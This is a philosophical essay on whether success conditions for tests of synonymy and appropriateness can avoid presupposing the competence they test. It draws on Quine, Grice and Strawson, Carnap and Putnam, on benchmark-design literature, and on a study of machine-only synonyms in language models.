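# Testing Linguistic Competence: Why Success Is Hard to Define Without Circularity

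## What is a success condition, and when does it depend on context?

Linguistic competence is the ability to use one's knowledge of a language to produce and understand utterances. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines it roughly this way and contrasts it with linguistic performance, which is what speakers do with the language in practice. Schools test competence in pupils, and engineers now test something like it in large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue it or respond to it. Both kinds of test need a success condition, which states what a response must be like to count as doing the task, and a checker, which is the person, rule or program that decides whether a given response meets the condition. These are easy to supply for sums but not for much of language use, where the worry is that the checker must already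 have the ability being tested.

Someone asked to reword "The patient died on Tuesday" might write "The patient passed away on Tuesday." That wording suits a letter to the family but suits a medical chart less well, because a chart is a plain record and the softer phrase adds nothing. "The patient kicked the bucket on Tuesday" reports the same fact but is wrong in both places.

So whoever rewords the sentence has to preserve both synonymy, or sameness of meaning between words or sentences, and appropriateness, the fit of an utterance to its situation, including its audience, its purpose and the social norms in force. "Kicked the bucket" keeps the meaning, at least on most views of what meaning includes, but does not fit. Even with a list of polite phrases, a checker could not judge the fit from the phrase alone and would have to look at the sentence around it. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022),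 a corpus of potentially euphemistic terms, lists "pass away" among 58 terms that occur both as euphemisms and literally, with 18 examples of each.

### Capabilities, queries and success

The vocabulary of success conditions comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024). The paper defines a capability as whatever fills the blank in "this model is able to ...". To evaluate a capability, a tester needs queries, which are circumstances that give an opportunity to show the ability, and a success condition for each query. The paper's example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds on it when his verdict matches what the testers already know about the vase.

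On their account, roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This definition depends on the word "succeed", so a capability is only as well defined as its success condition. A model can also meet the condition without using the capability. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. In that case 57 is clearly right, and the doubt is about whether the answer shows an ability to add. With "passed away" on a medical chart, it is already unclear how the response should be judged.

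Addition shows what a good success condition looks like. For the capability of adding positive two-digit integers, a query is a pair (x, y), and a response succeeds when it matches x + y. Harding and Sharadin use the field's term "gold label" for a correct output that someone specifies beforehand. It may seem that whoever writes the label has to add, which would put the ability under test into the check. But two rules reduce addition to counting:

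- x + 0 = x
- x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

A child who has not yet learned to add can use pebbles to check that 23 + 34 = 57, by starting at 23 and counting on by one 34 times.

Harding and Sharadin's other example is classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They specify the query (a particular review) and cover the rest with "and so on". That is fair enough for their purposes, but what they leave out is the hard part, because this example has nothing like the pebbles to check an answer against. Somebody has to read the review and decide whether it is positive. A star rating beside the text would help a little, but it records what the reviewer thought of the film, and the text may convey something else.

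People who work on such tasks notice the difference. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners of natural language processing (building programs that handle human language) to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field understands each of eight tasks. Scores for sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6. Machine translation seemed better defined, but no task got a 6 from everyone. These ratings are impressions, mostly from academics. But the paper supports them by arguing that sentiment analysis assumes that "sentiment" has a clear definition, that a reader can recover it from the text alone, and that most people will read the same expression the same way.

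Harding and Sharadin also suspect that some capabilities will never have a good benchmark (a fixed set of queries with a scoring rule). They call these capabilities "benchmark-resistant" because no test written in advance and run without a researcher's judgement would suit them. Their examples resist benchmarks for different reasons. Writing beautiful poetry is partly subjective. Most people cannot make novel scientific discoveries, and so understand that capability poorly. Designing new pathogens is too dangerous to train a model to do. Organising one particular user's calendar is too specific.

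Only the poetry and calendar examples clearly bear on success conditions. Danger is a reason not to run a test, but it does not determine what would count as success. Difficulty does not determine this either, since a program can check a formal proof that no person had been able to find. Rewording a sentence for a bereaved family resembles both the poetry and calendar examples, because judging the result requires taste and depends on one particular reader.

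### What the description of a task leaves open

Describing the task more carefully seems the obvious remedy, and a formal definition of a task helps show how much this can achieve. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with natural language on at least one side. Formally, it is a tuple (S, A, L, D), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, L: S → A is a function, and D is a task description to which L must conform. One can specify the intended function in two ways. An intensional description states the relation in words, for instance that the output must be a translation of the input. An extensional specification gives a dataset of example pairs (x₁, y₁), ..., (xₘ, yₘ), on the assumption that y = L(x) for every pair.

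Only D determines which outputs are right; the sets and the function do not. Schlangen points out that D is typically informal and relies on notions from outside the definition, such as "translation". *Translating near-synonyms* discusses an English and a French text in which "plan" corresponds once to *entend bien*, which is formal, and once to *envisagent de*, which is neutral. The English loses this difference. According to the paper, a translation probably does not always need to preserve the style of particular words. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide when it does. Subramonian and colleagues add the cases of ambiguous source sentences and of language pairs in which only one language has grammatical gender. So whether a translation is adequate is sometimes a matter of judgement, even though the practitioners in their study thought the task was fairly well defined.

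Examples cannot settle what the word means, because any finite list of pairs is compatible with many different functions, and someone still has to decide whether each pair belongs on the list. Schlangen calls this step verification, which means checking that each pair is correct relative to the intensional description. Validation is a separate matter, since a thousand accurate captions for pictures of giraffes would pass verification and still represent image description badly. The mathematics is also awkward because L is a function, so each input has exactly one right output, whereas "The patient died on Tuesday" has many good rewordings. A relation R ⊆ S × A would fit better, but D would then have to pick out a whole set of acceptable outputs for each input, and nobody can list them all.

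*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020), a later and shorter version of the same work, shows how a task description changes when it is given to annotators, the people who label the examples. The task of classifying entailment between sentences (roughly, whether one follows from the other) becomes an instruction to consider a situation that sentence A describes well, and to mark whether sentence B could normally describe it too. The instruction replaces the technical term with "well" and "normally", which annotators can apply only by drawing on their own command of the language. Schlangen advises designers to make sure that a task poses an unambiguous challenge to capable language users. The advice is sound, but it also makes the measurement depend on capable language users.

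### Three properties that come apart

People who call scoring "objective" often conflate three properties of a success condition. A condition is context-free when whether a response meets it depends only on the stated input and the response, not on who is speaking, to whom, or why. It is independent when someone can state and apply it without using the ability under test. It is machine-checkable when a program can determine whether a response meets it.

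Counting the words in a sentence has all three. A programmer can write the check in a few lines after settling on a convention for hyphens and contractions, and the answer is the same for every speaker. But counting is hardly a linguistic ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests language models on invented languages, excludes it on the grounds that linguistic competence does not require it. A task with a clean success condition can still be linguistically relevant, since the inventor of a language can write down its rules.

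A success condition can apply across contexts and still depend on the annotator's feel for the language. *Annotation guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021), which covers a collection of over 100,000 Finnish sentence pairs, reserves the top label for pairs in which either sentence can replace the other in all reasonably imaginable contexts without changing the meaning. The label therefore doesn't depend on a particular speaker or audience. But no annotator can check every context, so annotators have to rely on their feel for Finnish. The guidelines tell them to set aside absurd situations, and to treat two words as synonyms if they can imagine someone else using them that way, even if they wouldn't do so themselves. *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) reports that individual annotators, who had a 17-page manual, matched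 the team's consensus label 68.7 per cent of the time when the finer subcategories were also counted.

Under these guidelines both "passed away" and "kicked the bucket" would presumably count as paraphrases of "died", the latter with a flag for a difference in style. As a rule of thumb for that flag, annotators imagine a machine that receives one sentence and produces the other, and ask whether this would be desirable, so they still have to judge appropriateness. Only a minority of pairs in the corpus meet the strict condition without a flag. Chang, Pyysalo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations*, counted 34,561 naturally occurring pairs from film and television subtitles. Of these, 8,578 were interchangeable without reservation, 963 differed only in style, and 263 were not paraphrases. The remaining 24,757, about 72 per cent, were equivalent only in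 their context, only in one direction, or except for a small grammatical difference. Annotators had picked the pairs for being dissimilar, so the proportions are weak evidence about rewording in general.

A success condition can depend on context and still be checked independently. When several people are asked for their date of birth, "the fourth of May 1980" may be the right answer from one person and the wrong answer from another. We can check each answer against a register of births without judging what makes a good answer to a question. Dependence on context therefore doesn't by itself make the definition of success circular.

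A success condition can be checked by a machine and still depend on someone's grasp of meaning. In a multiple-choice quiz on synonyms, a program only has to compare the letter the candidate ticked with a stored letter, but whoever wrote the answer key had to know what the words mean. The same is true of scoring a rewording by the words it shares with a model answer, since a person who understood the original had to write that answer.

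Some success conditions are independent but not machine-checkable. Suppose someone is told to "put the red cup on the top shelf". An onlooker who knows no English can tell whether the listener has done it by comparing the shelf with a photograph of how it should look. A program that has only the transcript cannot tell, though one with a camera might.

A tester can try to make a success condition context-free by writing the context into the input, such as "reword this for a letter to the patient's widow". In Schlangen's terms, this makes the states in S richer. It works fully for dates of birth, since the input only needs to name the speaker. It works only partly for the letter, because someone has to know which features of the situation to include. Perhaps the widow is a nurse and used the word "died" herself on the telephone. Even with a full description, the checker still has to judge whether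 the phrase fits.

Conversation makes such descriptions even harder to complete. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) sorts uses of language by how interactive they are and how much context the parties share. Following the linguist Charles Fillmore, he treats face-to-face conversation as the basic case. The large general benchmarks of the time all used texts with little interaction and little shared context.

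A success condition can also depend on context through the tester's purpose. Kanerva and colleagues observe that two sentences differing only in tense or number might count as full paraphrases for a search engine but not as paraphrases at all for a program that rewords text. For this reason, *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, requires designers to define the capability they want to measure and to tie the definition to the benchmark's intended use. This kind of dependence is fairly harmless because the tester can choose a purpose and state it.

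### The problem as an argument

What remains is the want of an independent condition. The difficulty can take the form of an argument:

1. To test whether someone can do a task, a tester needs a success condition and a checker who applies it.
2. For judging synonymy and for speaking appropriately, nobody can state a condition that gets the cases right and avoids terms such as "same meaning" and "fitting".
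3. To apply a condition that contains those terms, the checker has to judge sameness of meaning or fit, which is the ability under test.
4. Answers written in advance, agreement among people, practical results and a second language model all rely on that same judgement at some point.
5. If a check relies on the ability under test, a person who doubts the verdict has no separate reason to accept it.
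6. Therefore no test of these abilities gives such a person a separate reason to accept its verdicts.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but some premises are weaker than others. A single definition that did for synonymy what counting does for addition would refute the claim that no one can state a suitable condition (2). The claim about substitutes (4) combines four claims, and could be true of answer keys but false of practical results. The inference that a check is worthless if the examiner relies on the ability being tested (5) conflicts most clearly with ordinary practice. Examiners in French speak French, and few people think worse of the examination for it. A parent who doubts that a pupil knows French has no particular reason to doubt the examiner. But someone who doubts that there is any fact about which phrase fits a letter of condolence will doubt the examiner too, so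 the argument can beg the question only against this second kind of doubter.

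## Is there a test for sameness of meaning that does not presuppose it?

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher Quine (1951) made the best-known case that no one can state an independent condition for synonymy. He was attacking the distinction between analytic statements, true because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, true because of how the world is. To explain "analytic" he needed an account of synonymy, so he examined the existing accounts. He argued that each either counts expressions with different meanings as synonyms or relies on a notion just as unclear as synonymy.

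Two sentences show why he needed such an account:

- No unmarried man is married.
- No bachelor is married.

"No unmarried man is married" is a logical truth because it stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". So if we could tell which expressions are synonyms, we could also tell which statements of this sort are analytic.

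Quine pointed out that a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" does so because he believes that speakers already use the two expressions as synonyms. His dictionary entry is a claim about usage that could be wrong, so it can't be what makes the expressions synonymous. The one exception Quine allowed is a new abbreviation, which is synonymous with the longer expression simply because someone introduced it and announced what it stands for.

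### Swapping words without changing the truth

A more promising test uses substitution. On this proposal two expressions are synonymous when either can replace the other in every sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood or a falsehood into a truth. If C(x) is a sentence containing the expression x, and C(y) is the same sentence with y in its place, the condition is:

x and y are synonymous if and only if C(x) and C(y) have the same truth value for every context C.

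The test is attractive because the tester only has to judge whether sentences are true, and never directly whether two expressions mean the same.

Taken literally, the condition fails even for "bachelor" and "unmarried man." A bachelor of arts may be married, and "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" becomes false when "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor" inside the quotation marks. Quine set such cases aside by treating "bachelor of arts" and the quotation as single words, so the test does not apply to their parts. He also limited the test to "cognitive synonymy," which ignores associations and poetic quality. By that standard, "The patient passed away" and "The patient kicked the bucket" could be synonymous, so even a successful test of this kind would not assess appropriateness.

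The test's strictness depends on which contexts the language contains. Quine considered a language with predicates, variables, words such as "not", "and" and "or", and the quantifiers "every" and "some", which is adequate for classical mathematics and most of science. Suppose, as he did for the sake of example, that all and only creatures with a heart have kidneys, and write H for "creature with a heart" and K for "creature with kidneys". Then Hx and Kx have the same truth value for every x. "Not", "and" and "or" build sentences whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts, and "every" and "some" depend only on which things satisfy a predicate. Replacing H with K therefore cannot change the truth value of any sentence in the language. Yet the two predicates differ in meaning, so passing the test in this language shows only that predicates are coextensive, or true of the same things.

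A test of linguistic competence has to distinguish synonymy from coextension, though Quine conceded that coextension is close enough to synonymy for most purposes. A pupil who explains "creature with a heart" as "creature with kidneys" has made a mistake about English, even if he never misclassifies an animal.

Adding the word "necessarily" to the language makes the test strong enough. We can start from a sentence that nobody disputes:

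Necessarily, all and only creatures with hearts are creatures with hearts.

If we replace the second "creatures with hearts" with "creatures with kidneys", the result is false, since there could have been an animal with a heart and no kidneys. The same kind of substitution with bachelors gives "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men", which is still true. The test now distinguishes the two pairs, but only because Quine stipulated that putting "necessarily" before a statement produces a truth exactly when the statement is analytic. (If "necessarily" also covered the laws of nature, any two predicates linked by a law would pass.) To decide whether the sentence about bachelors is true, the tester must already know that "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is true by virtue of meaning, and so doesn't need the test. Quine called the argument "not flatly circular, but something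 like it".

Rudolf Carnap, the logician Quine was mainly responding to, had defined such notions for artificial languages with explicit rules. If the rules of a language L₀ list all its analytic statements, anyone can use the list to sort the statements of L₀ without error. Quine objected that the list explains "analytic for L₀" but not "analytic", because it gives no reason to call this class of statements, rather than some other, analytic.

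This is a fair complaint about an explanation, but it matters less to a tester. The inventor of a language can stipulate which of its words are synonyms, much as in Quine's exception for abbreviations, and then check whether a learner respects the stipulation. The difficulty returns when the same test is run in English, where nobody stipulated most of the synonyms.

### Reports of what people believe

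English also contains contexts that make the substitution test too strict. Benson Mates published the problem in 1950 as an objection to Carnap's account of synonymy. *Interpretative Modesty* (McCullagh, 2018) discusses it through an example from Saul Kripke, who takes "doctor" and "physician" to be synonyms:

- Some people doubt that everyone who believes that doctors are happy believes that physicians are happy.
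- Some people doubt that everyone who believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy.

The sentence with "physicians" could well be true. The sentence that mentions only doctors is presumably false, because it would be true only if someone doubted a triviality. Yet the only difference between them is that one has a synonym where the other repeats a word. We could write a similar pair for any two expressions, so if the test covers every context, English has no synonyms.

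The sentence with "physicians" might come to be true if an observer hears a woman accept both "Doctors are happy" and "Physicians are not happy" and takes her at her word. He concludes that she believes that doctors are happy and does not believe that physicians are, so he doubts that everyone who believes the first also believes the second.

Kripke replied that the woman is confused about the words, and that the observer seems confused too, since he takes her at face value. McCullagh answers that the sentence is about what the observer doubts, and he can doubt it whether or not he ought to. Kripke could insist that we should not attribute the doubt to so confused an observer, but a third person might still do so, and the same problem would then arise for that attribution. Hilary Putnam had suggested in 1954 that the two sentences behave differently because only one of them repeats a clause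 and so contains something with the form of a logical truth. McCullagh objects that some examples of this kind lack that feature.

One possible repair uses Kripke's principle that if two words are synonymous, a reflective speaker who is free of linguistic confusion and accepts a simple sentence with one of them will also accept it with the other. The principle is plausible, but using it as a test requires identifying the speakers who are free of confusion. The woman counts as confused because she treats "doctor" and "physician" as differing in meaning, and the tester can call her confused only if he already knows that the words mean the same thing.

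Another repair is to leave belief reports out of the test, but then we have to decide which other contexts to leave out. Suppes (1984), in *A puzzle about responses and congruence of meaning*, noticed that reports of response times raise a similar problem. Jones may take less than 200 milliseconds to agree that Cicero was bald and more than 200 to agree that Tully was, although "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same man. This difference probably concerns Jones's memory and has nothing to do with what the names mean, but anyone who says so is relying on a view about which differences are differences of meaning.

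### Concepts that people use without defining them

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, were willing to grant that "analytic", "necessary", "self-contradictory" and "synonymous" form a family of words that no one can strictly define without using other words in the family, but they denied that this makes the family suspect. On their reading, Quine wants an explanation of "synonymous" that uses no other word in the family and states a feature that all and only synonymous pairs have. Very few words could meet that standard. "Morally wrong" and "blameworthy" belong to one similar family, and "true", "statement" and "denial" belong to another, but hardly anyone concludes that these words are senseless.

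Grice and Strawson argued that "analytic" and "synthetic" mark some distinction because people who use the terms mostly agree about where to apply them. They agree about new examples as well as the ones in their textbooks, and they tend to hesitate over the same ones. Grice and Strawson held that a pair of contrasting words marks some distinction if people apply the words in the same way to an open-ended range of cases. They also argued that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, then two sentences are synonymous when every true answer to that question for one is also a true answer for the other. So someone who rejects talk of synonymous sentences as senseless must also reject talk of what a sentence means, and with it the idea of a correct translation.

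Agreement on new cases is good evidence that people are responding to something, though it may not be what they think it is. Grice and Strawson themselves noted that philosophers influenced by a mistaken theory might all sort statements the same way because of how the statements look in light of that theory. They replied that a critic would have to argue that there is such an illusion, and that the lack of a definition is no argument for it. This reply seems right, and it is enough to answer someone who denies that synonymy exists. It is less useful to someone who accepts that synonymy exists and wants to check a particular judgment about whether two expressions are synonymous.

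Hard cases do not discredit the concept of analyticity either. Quine could not tell whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and blamed the word "analytic". Grice and Strawson suggested asking instead whether the sentence is true. We still hesitate, because we are unsure whether a point of green light counts as extended, so the trouble lies with "extended".

They also showed how to explain one member of the family without using the others. Suppose a man claims that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We would not believe him, but if the child came in and expounded the theory, we would have to admit he was right. Now suppose the man claims that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists he does not mean that the child is precocious or has some freakish condition. We would eventually stop disbelieving him and say that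 we did not understand him. No child he could bring in would lead us to say his claim was literally true. A pupil can learn what "logically impossible" means from examples like this.

Grice and Strawson's explanation doesn't depend on the family of interdefined terms that includes "analytic" and "synonymous", as they said, because it ends with the difference between not believing a claim and not understanding it. But the listener finds the claim that a three-year-old is an adult unintelligible only because he knows what "adult" means. The explanation deals well with the circle among definitions, but leaves the separate problem that whoever checks for sameness of meaning needs the linguistic competence being tested.

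Grice and Strawson were less successful with an account of synonymy that Quine had considered and rejected, on which two statements are synonymous when the same experiences would confirm or disconfirm them. Quine objected that no statement has evidence of its own, because what counts for or against it depends on what else we accept. They amended the account so that two statements are synonymous when, given the same assumptions about other statements, the same experiences confirm or disconfirm both to the same degree. They wanted only to show that Quine's view leaves room for the amended account, not to defend it.

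The difficulty with this test is deciding which assumptions to allow. Suppose we assume that some bachelors are married. Tom's wedding photographs are then stronger evidence against "Tom is an unmarried man" than against "Tom is a bachelor", so the two statements fail the test. We could disallow the assumption because it is self-contradictory, but "self-contradictory" in this sense belongs to the same family of notions as sameness of meaning. If we disallow it merely because everyone thinks it false, we must also disallow "Some creatures with hearts have no kidneys", and then coextensive expressions pass the test again.

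### Asking a speaker

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, answered Quine's demand for behavioural criteria. He imagined a linguist studying the German of a speaker named Karl. The linguist can point to things and find out which ones Karl will call *Pferd*, which he won't, and which he hesitates over. This gives the word's extension for Karl, at least among nearby things. But the linguist still can't tell whether the dictionary entry should be "horse" or "horse or unicorn", because there are no unicorns and both entries fit the same things.

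Carnap's solution was to ask about things that do not exist. The linguist describes a horse-like animal with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or shows Karl a picture of one, and asks whether he would call it *Pferd*. A no supports the entry "horse", and a yes supports "horse or unicorn". So the two entries are different hypotheses that evidence can decide between, even though both apply to the same actual animals.

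The same method should separate the pair that the extensional test could not. If the linguist describes an animal that has a heart but gets rid of its waste through some organ other than kidneys, a speaker will presumably be willing to call it a creature with a heart but not a creature with kidneys. Carnap defined the intension of a word for a speaker, roughly, as the general condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a given time when they have the same intension for the speaker then.

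This requires little of the linguist. He has to recognise when Karl says yes and when he says no, and he needs enough German to describe the imaginary animal without using the word he is investigating. The description is tricky because an ordinary German phrase for "like a horse" would contain *Pferd*, but using the picture avoids this problem. He does not need to know beforehand which German expressions are synonyms.

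The linguist still has to choose which cases to ask about, and this may seem to bring back Quine's family of terms. Carnap wanted the linguist to consider every logically possible case, meaning every case that one can describe without self-contradiction, even if the laws of nature exclude it. But in practice the linguist can often avoid asking what is logically possible. To compare "bachelor" with "unmarried man", he can describe a man who has a wife, which is certainly possible, and ask whether each expression applies to that man. He need not decide whether there could be a married bachelor.

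The test still needs a judgement, which Karl supplies. This is acceptable if the aim is to find out what the words mean to Karl, but his own answers cannot be the standard for whether his German is correct. Karl may also have no answer, because he has not settled what his word means in every case. Carnap observed that Karl has no trouble applying *Mensch* ("human being") to the creatures he meets, but has probably never considered what to call an animal midway between a man and a dog, or a man and a hawk. Kent, in a thesis on the analytic-synthetic distinction, found Carnap's criterion defective because of "a partial circularity" and because it does not clarify synonymy within a single language.

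Carnap found support in the work of the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who published a book in 1953 on testing synonymy with questionnaires. Naess gave people pairs of sentences in specified contexts. In questions that Carnap quotes, Naess asked them whether the two sentences expressed the same assertion to them, and whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject the other.

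An investigator can count the answers to either question without knowing the language. But respondents who say whether two sentences express the same assertion are making the judgement that we wanted a test for. It is better to ask whether they would accept one sentence and reject the other in some circumstances, since people can answer that without any theory of meaning. They still have to keep the meanings fixed while they imagine the circumstances. Someone who pictures a country where "physician" means "plumber" can accept "Doctors are happy" and reject "Physicians are happy". The investigator has to exclude that answer, and his reason will be that "physician" has changed its meaning.

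Quine later offered his own behavioural substitute, summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*. The stimulus meaning of a sentence for a person is, roughly, the class of stimulations that would prompt the person to assent to it. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for that person if they have the same stimulus meaning. To apply this test, a tester needs to recognise little more than assent. But if someone is convinced that all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, the same sights may well prompt assent to "That has a heart" and "That has kidneys". The tester then cannot distinguish what the person means from what he believes.

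### Examining a robot

Carnap thought that an investigator could, in principle, do without questions by looking inside the speaker. This was impracticable with people, so he imagined a robot whose blueprint the investigator has. The robot has one input for seeing objects, another for written descriptions, and a third for a predicate. It answers yes or no, or abstains, according to whether the predicate applies to what it has seen or read about. The investigator can calculate from the blueprint what the robot would answer, even for a description of something physically impossible, such as iron that is liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit.

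The investigator could test whether two predicates are synonymous for the robot by comparing its answers to both for every object and description. He would not need to understand either predicate. This test comes closer to being independent of the notion of synonymy than anything Quine considered.

The weakness is that a robot can store facts as well as rules for using words. If its designers have built in the information that creatures with hearts have kidneys, it may apply both "has a heart" and "has kidneys" as soon as it detects a heart. Carnap avoided this by supposing that the robot draws only logical conclusions from the descriptions it receives. But we could not tell from the blueprint which stored items were rules of meaning and which were beliefs about animals unless the designers had labelled them. Quine had made a similar point about artificial languages, where semantical rules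 seemed to differ from other truths only by appearing under the heading "Semantical Rules".

### Putnam on interpretation

Putnam thought that no procedure could draw this line between meaning and belief by itself. In *Computational psychology and interpretation theory*, an essay first printed in 1983, Putnam (2010) describes an argument with Zenon Pylyshyn, who had claimed that cognitive psychology is impossible without a well-defined notion of sameness of content for mental representations. Putnam rejected the claim and connected his reasons with Donald Davidson's work on how one person can interpret another. In a later book he defended the view, which he credited to Quine and Davidson, that sameness of meaning has no criterion beyond the practice of interpretation.

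What people conclude from an observation depends on many of their other beliefs. So when two speakers disagree about a case, they may mean different things by a word, or they may mean the same thing and hold different beliefs. A chemist of 1880 would have said that nobody can split an atom, and a chemist today says that people do it routinely. It is more natural to say that the earlier chemist was wrong about atoms than that "atom" has changed its meaning, because this makes better sense of the rest of what the two of them say. An interpreter decides this by weighing what it was reasonable for each chemist to believe, and no single feature of the word or the speaker settles it.

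If that is right, a complete theory of sameness of meaning would have to include a theory of reasonable belief, and so would be something like a theory of general intelligence. Putnam did not conclude that a machine could never be intelligent, and he still held that a machine and a human being could in principle work in much the same way at a suitable level of description. But he saw a limit to what we could know about human rationality. Drawing on arguments of the kind the logician Kurt Gödel made famous, he held that if a formal description captured all our means of reasoning, we could not use those means to justify the claim that it was correct.

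Putnam recognised that this does not show that there is no such description. He also replied that infinitely many formal descriptions fit us, so it is unclear what would make one of them the correct account of how we ought to reason. Even if we accept this, it is an argument against a complete theory, and a tester needs much less. A procedure that agreed with good interpreters about most pairs of sentences would be useful, and we could support it with evidence, as we do other empirical claims, without a proof.

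A test is also not circular merely because the checker needs general intelligence, since a physics examiner needs it too. Synonymy is a special case because working out what other people mean is a large part of being able to use a language, so a checker who interprets is using some of the competence they are testing. Putnam's argument therefore makes it unlikely that anyone will find a condition that settles every case without an interpreter, but it leaves open how many cases a cruder procedure could settle.

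### A test that needs the synonyms first

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, faced this problem when designing tests for programs that answer questions about short stories. The tests check whether a program is compositional, meaning that it works out the meaning of a text from the meanings of its words and how they combine. One of them, substitutivity, checks whether the program gives the same answer when a synonym replaces a word or phrase. Duneau notes that this test seems to presuppose an interpretation that already determines which expressions are synonyms.

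Her solution is to assume one. She supposes that the correct answers for the task come from a function g that gives every fragment of text a value, and then defines the synonyms of a fragment d as the fragments with the same value:

syn(d) = {d′ : g(d) = g(d′)}

The tester measures the program's accuracy on a set of texts A and on a set B, which contains the same texts with synonyms put in. The score is the accuracy on A, reduced according to how far accuracy drops:

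score = (1 − 2 × drop) × accuracy on A

A program that is right 90 per cent of the time on A and 80 per cent on B has a drop of 0.1 and scores 0.72. Duneau compared neural networks with models built from quantum circuits, and they scored within 5 per cent of each other on this test.

We can assume g when testing whether a program respects certain synonyms, because in a small world of parks and milk a designer can say what they are. But the test cannot discover synonyms in English, because we would need g for English before we could run it.

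A task can also be too crude to separate expressions that differ in meaning. Duneau treats "is green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometer range" as synonyms because they pick out the same things, though by Quine's standards they are only coextensive. She also notes that Mary might believe that grass is green without believing anything about wavelengths. An interpretation that gives both phrases the same value therefore cannot distinguish a report that Mary believes grass is green from a report that she believes it reflects light in that range. If a task includes no questions about such beliefs, a function can give all the right answers and still treat the phrases as synonyms.

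### A synonym that works only on machines

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to supply the synonyms itself. They added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted only the list for the new word. They trained it on examples in which a request for the kind of answer the new word described was followed by a one-sentence answer. When they then asked the model for ten synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "absence", "no" and, to their surprise, "lack".

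The researchers tested the model's proposed synonym by putting it in place of the invented word and measuring how the answers changed, a method they call plug-in evaluation. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it seems unrelated to brevity to a human reader but makes models answer as if asked to be brief.

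The measurement does not presuppose sameness of meaning, since a program can count sentences without understanding them. But the two words had similar, not identical, effects. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences. In the main experiments, the invented word moved the model's responses 98 per cent of the way from their usual length to that average, while "lack" moved them about 65 per cent.

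Part of the effect might come from asking in such an odd way, since the researchers compared "lack" with no added request. Their later results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. When they tested other words that Gemma had offered as synonyms for a one-sentence answer, "statement" closed 86 per cent of the gap, but "record" closed none.

Some words that people would accept as synonyms did badly. The researchers trained another invented word to produce long answers, and Gemma offered "lengthy" and "detailed" as synonyms. Asking for a lengthy answer closed only 13 per cent of the gap between the usual length and that of the training examples, while the invented word itself closed only 36 per cent. Asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter. If having the same effect meant having the same meaning, "statement" would be closer in meaning to "one sentence long"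 than "lengthy" is to "long".

Plug-in evaluation is a substitution test with a single context, "Give me a ... answer", and here it measures only one feature of the result. Like Quine's test in an extensional language, it can therefore fail to distinguish different meanings that produce the same result. Perhaps the models take "a lack answer" to mean an answer that is lacking, and such answers tend to be short. Gemma's tiramisu recipe, which named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers followed by an instruction to repeat, fits this reading fairly well.

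Carnap's method suggests how to find out whether "lack" means "brief" or "deficient" to the model. An investigator could ask questions to which a brief answer and a deficient one would differ, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a request for a lack answer produced "Paris", that would support "brief", and if it produced "somewhere in Europe", that would support "deficient". The investigator would not need to know in advance what "lack" means to the model, but would have to think of the two readings and recognise a deficient answer.

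## Can appropriate speech be captured by a list of conditions?

A test of synonymy compares two expressions, but a test of appropriateness has to compare an utterance with a situation. Descartes expected machines to fail the second kind of test. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he allowed that someone could build a machine that utters words, and even one that utters particular words when something acts on its body, as a doll might cry out when squeezed. But he denied that it could vary its words so as "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", which he thought even the dullest people could do.

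Descartes meant this as a way to tell a human being from a machine that looks like one, but he did not explain what makes a reply appropriate. Chomsky (1968), in *Language and Mind*, held that appropriateness is a meaningful notion even though we cannot say clearly what it is. We can, for example, tell ordinary talk from the output of a computer that chooses words at random. Grice and Strawson defended "synonymous" in much the same way, and their defence works equally well for "appropriate". But a tester today usually has to choose between two fluent replies, which is harder than telling conversation from gibberish. A single purpose also seems unlikely to supply the missing definition since, as Chomsky observed, people use language to inform or mislead, to clarify their own thoughts, to show off or to play.

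### Language models and Descartes's test

In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) argues that language models do not pass Descartes's test. He uses three features of ordinary speech that Chomsky drew from Descartes and his followers. Speech is stimulus-free, meaning a situation may prompt a remark without causing it. It is unbounded, because a speaker can always produce new sentences to express new thoughts. It is also appropriate to the circumstances. For Carchidi, a language user must show all three at once.

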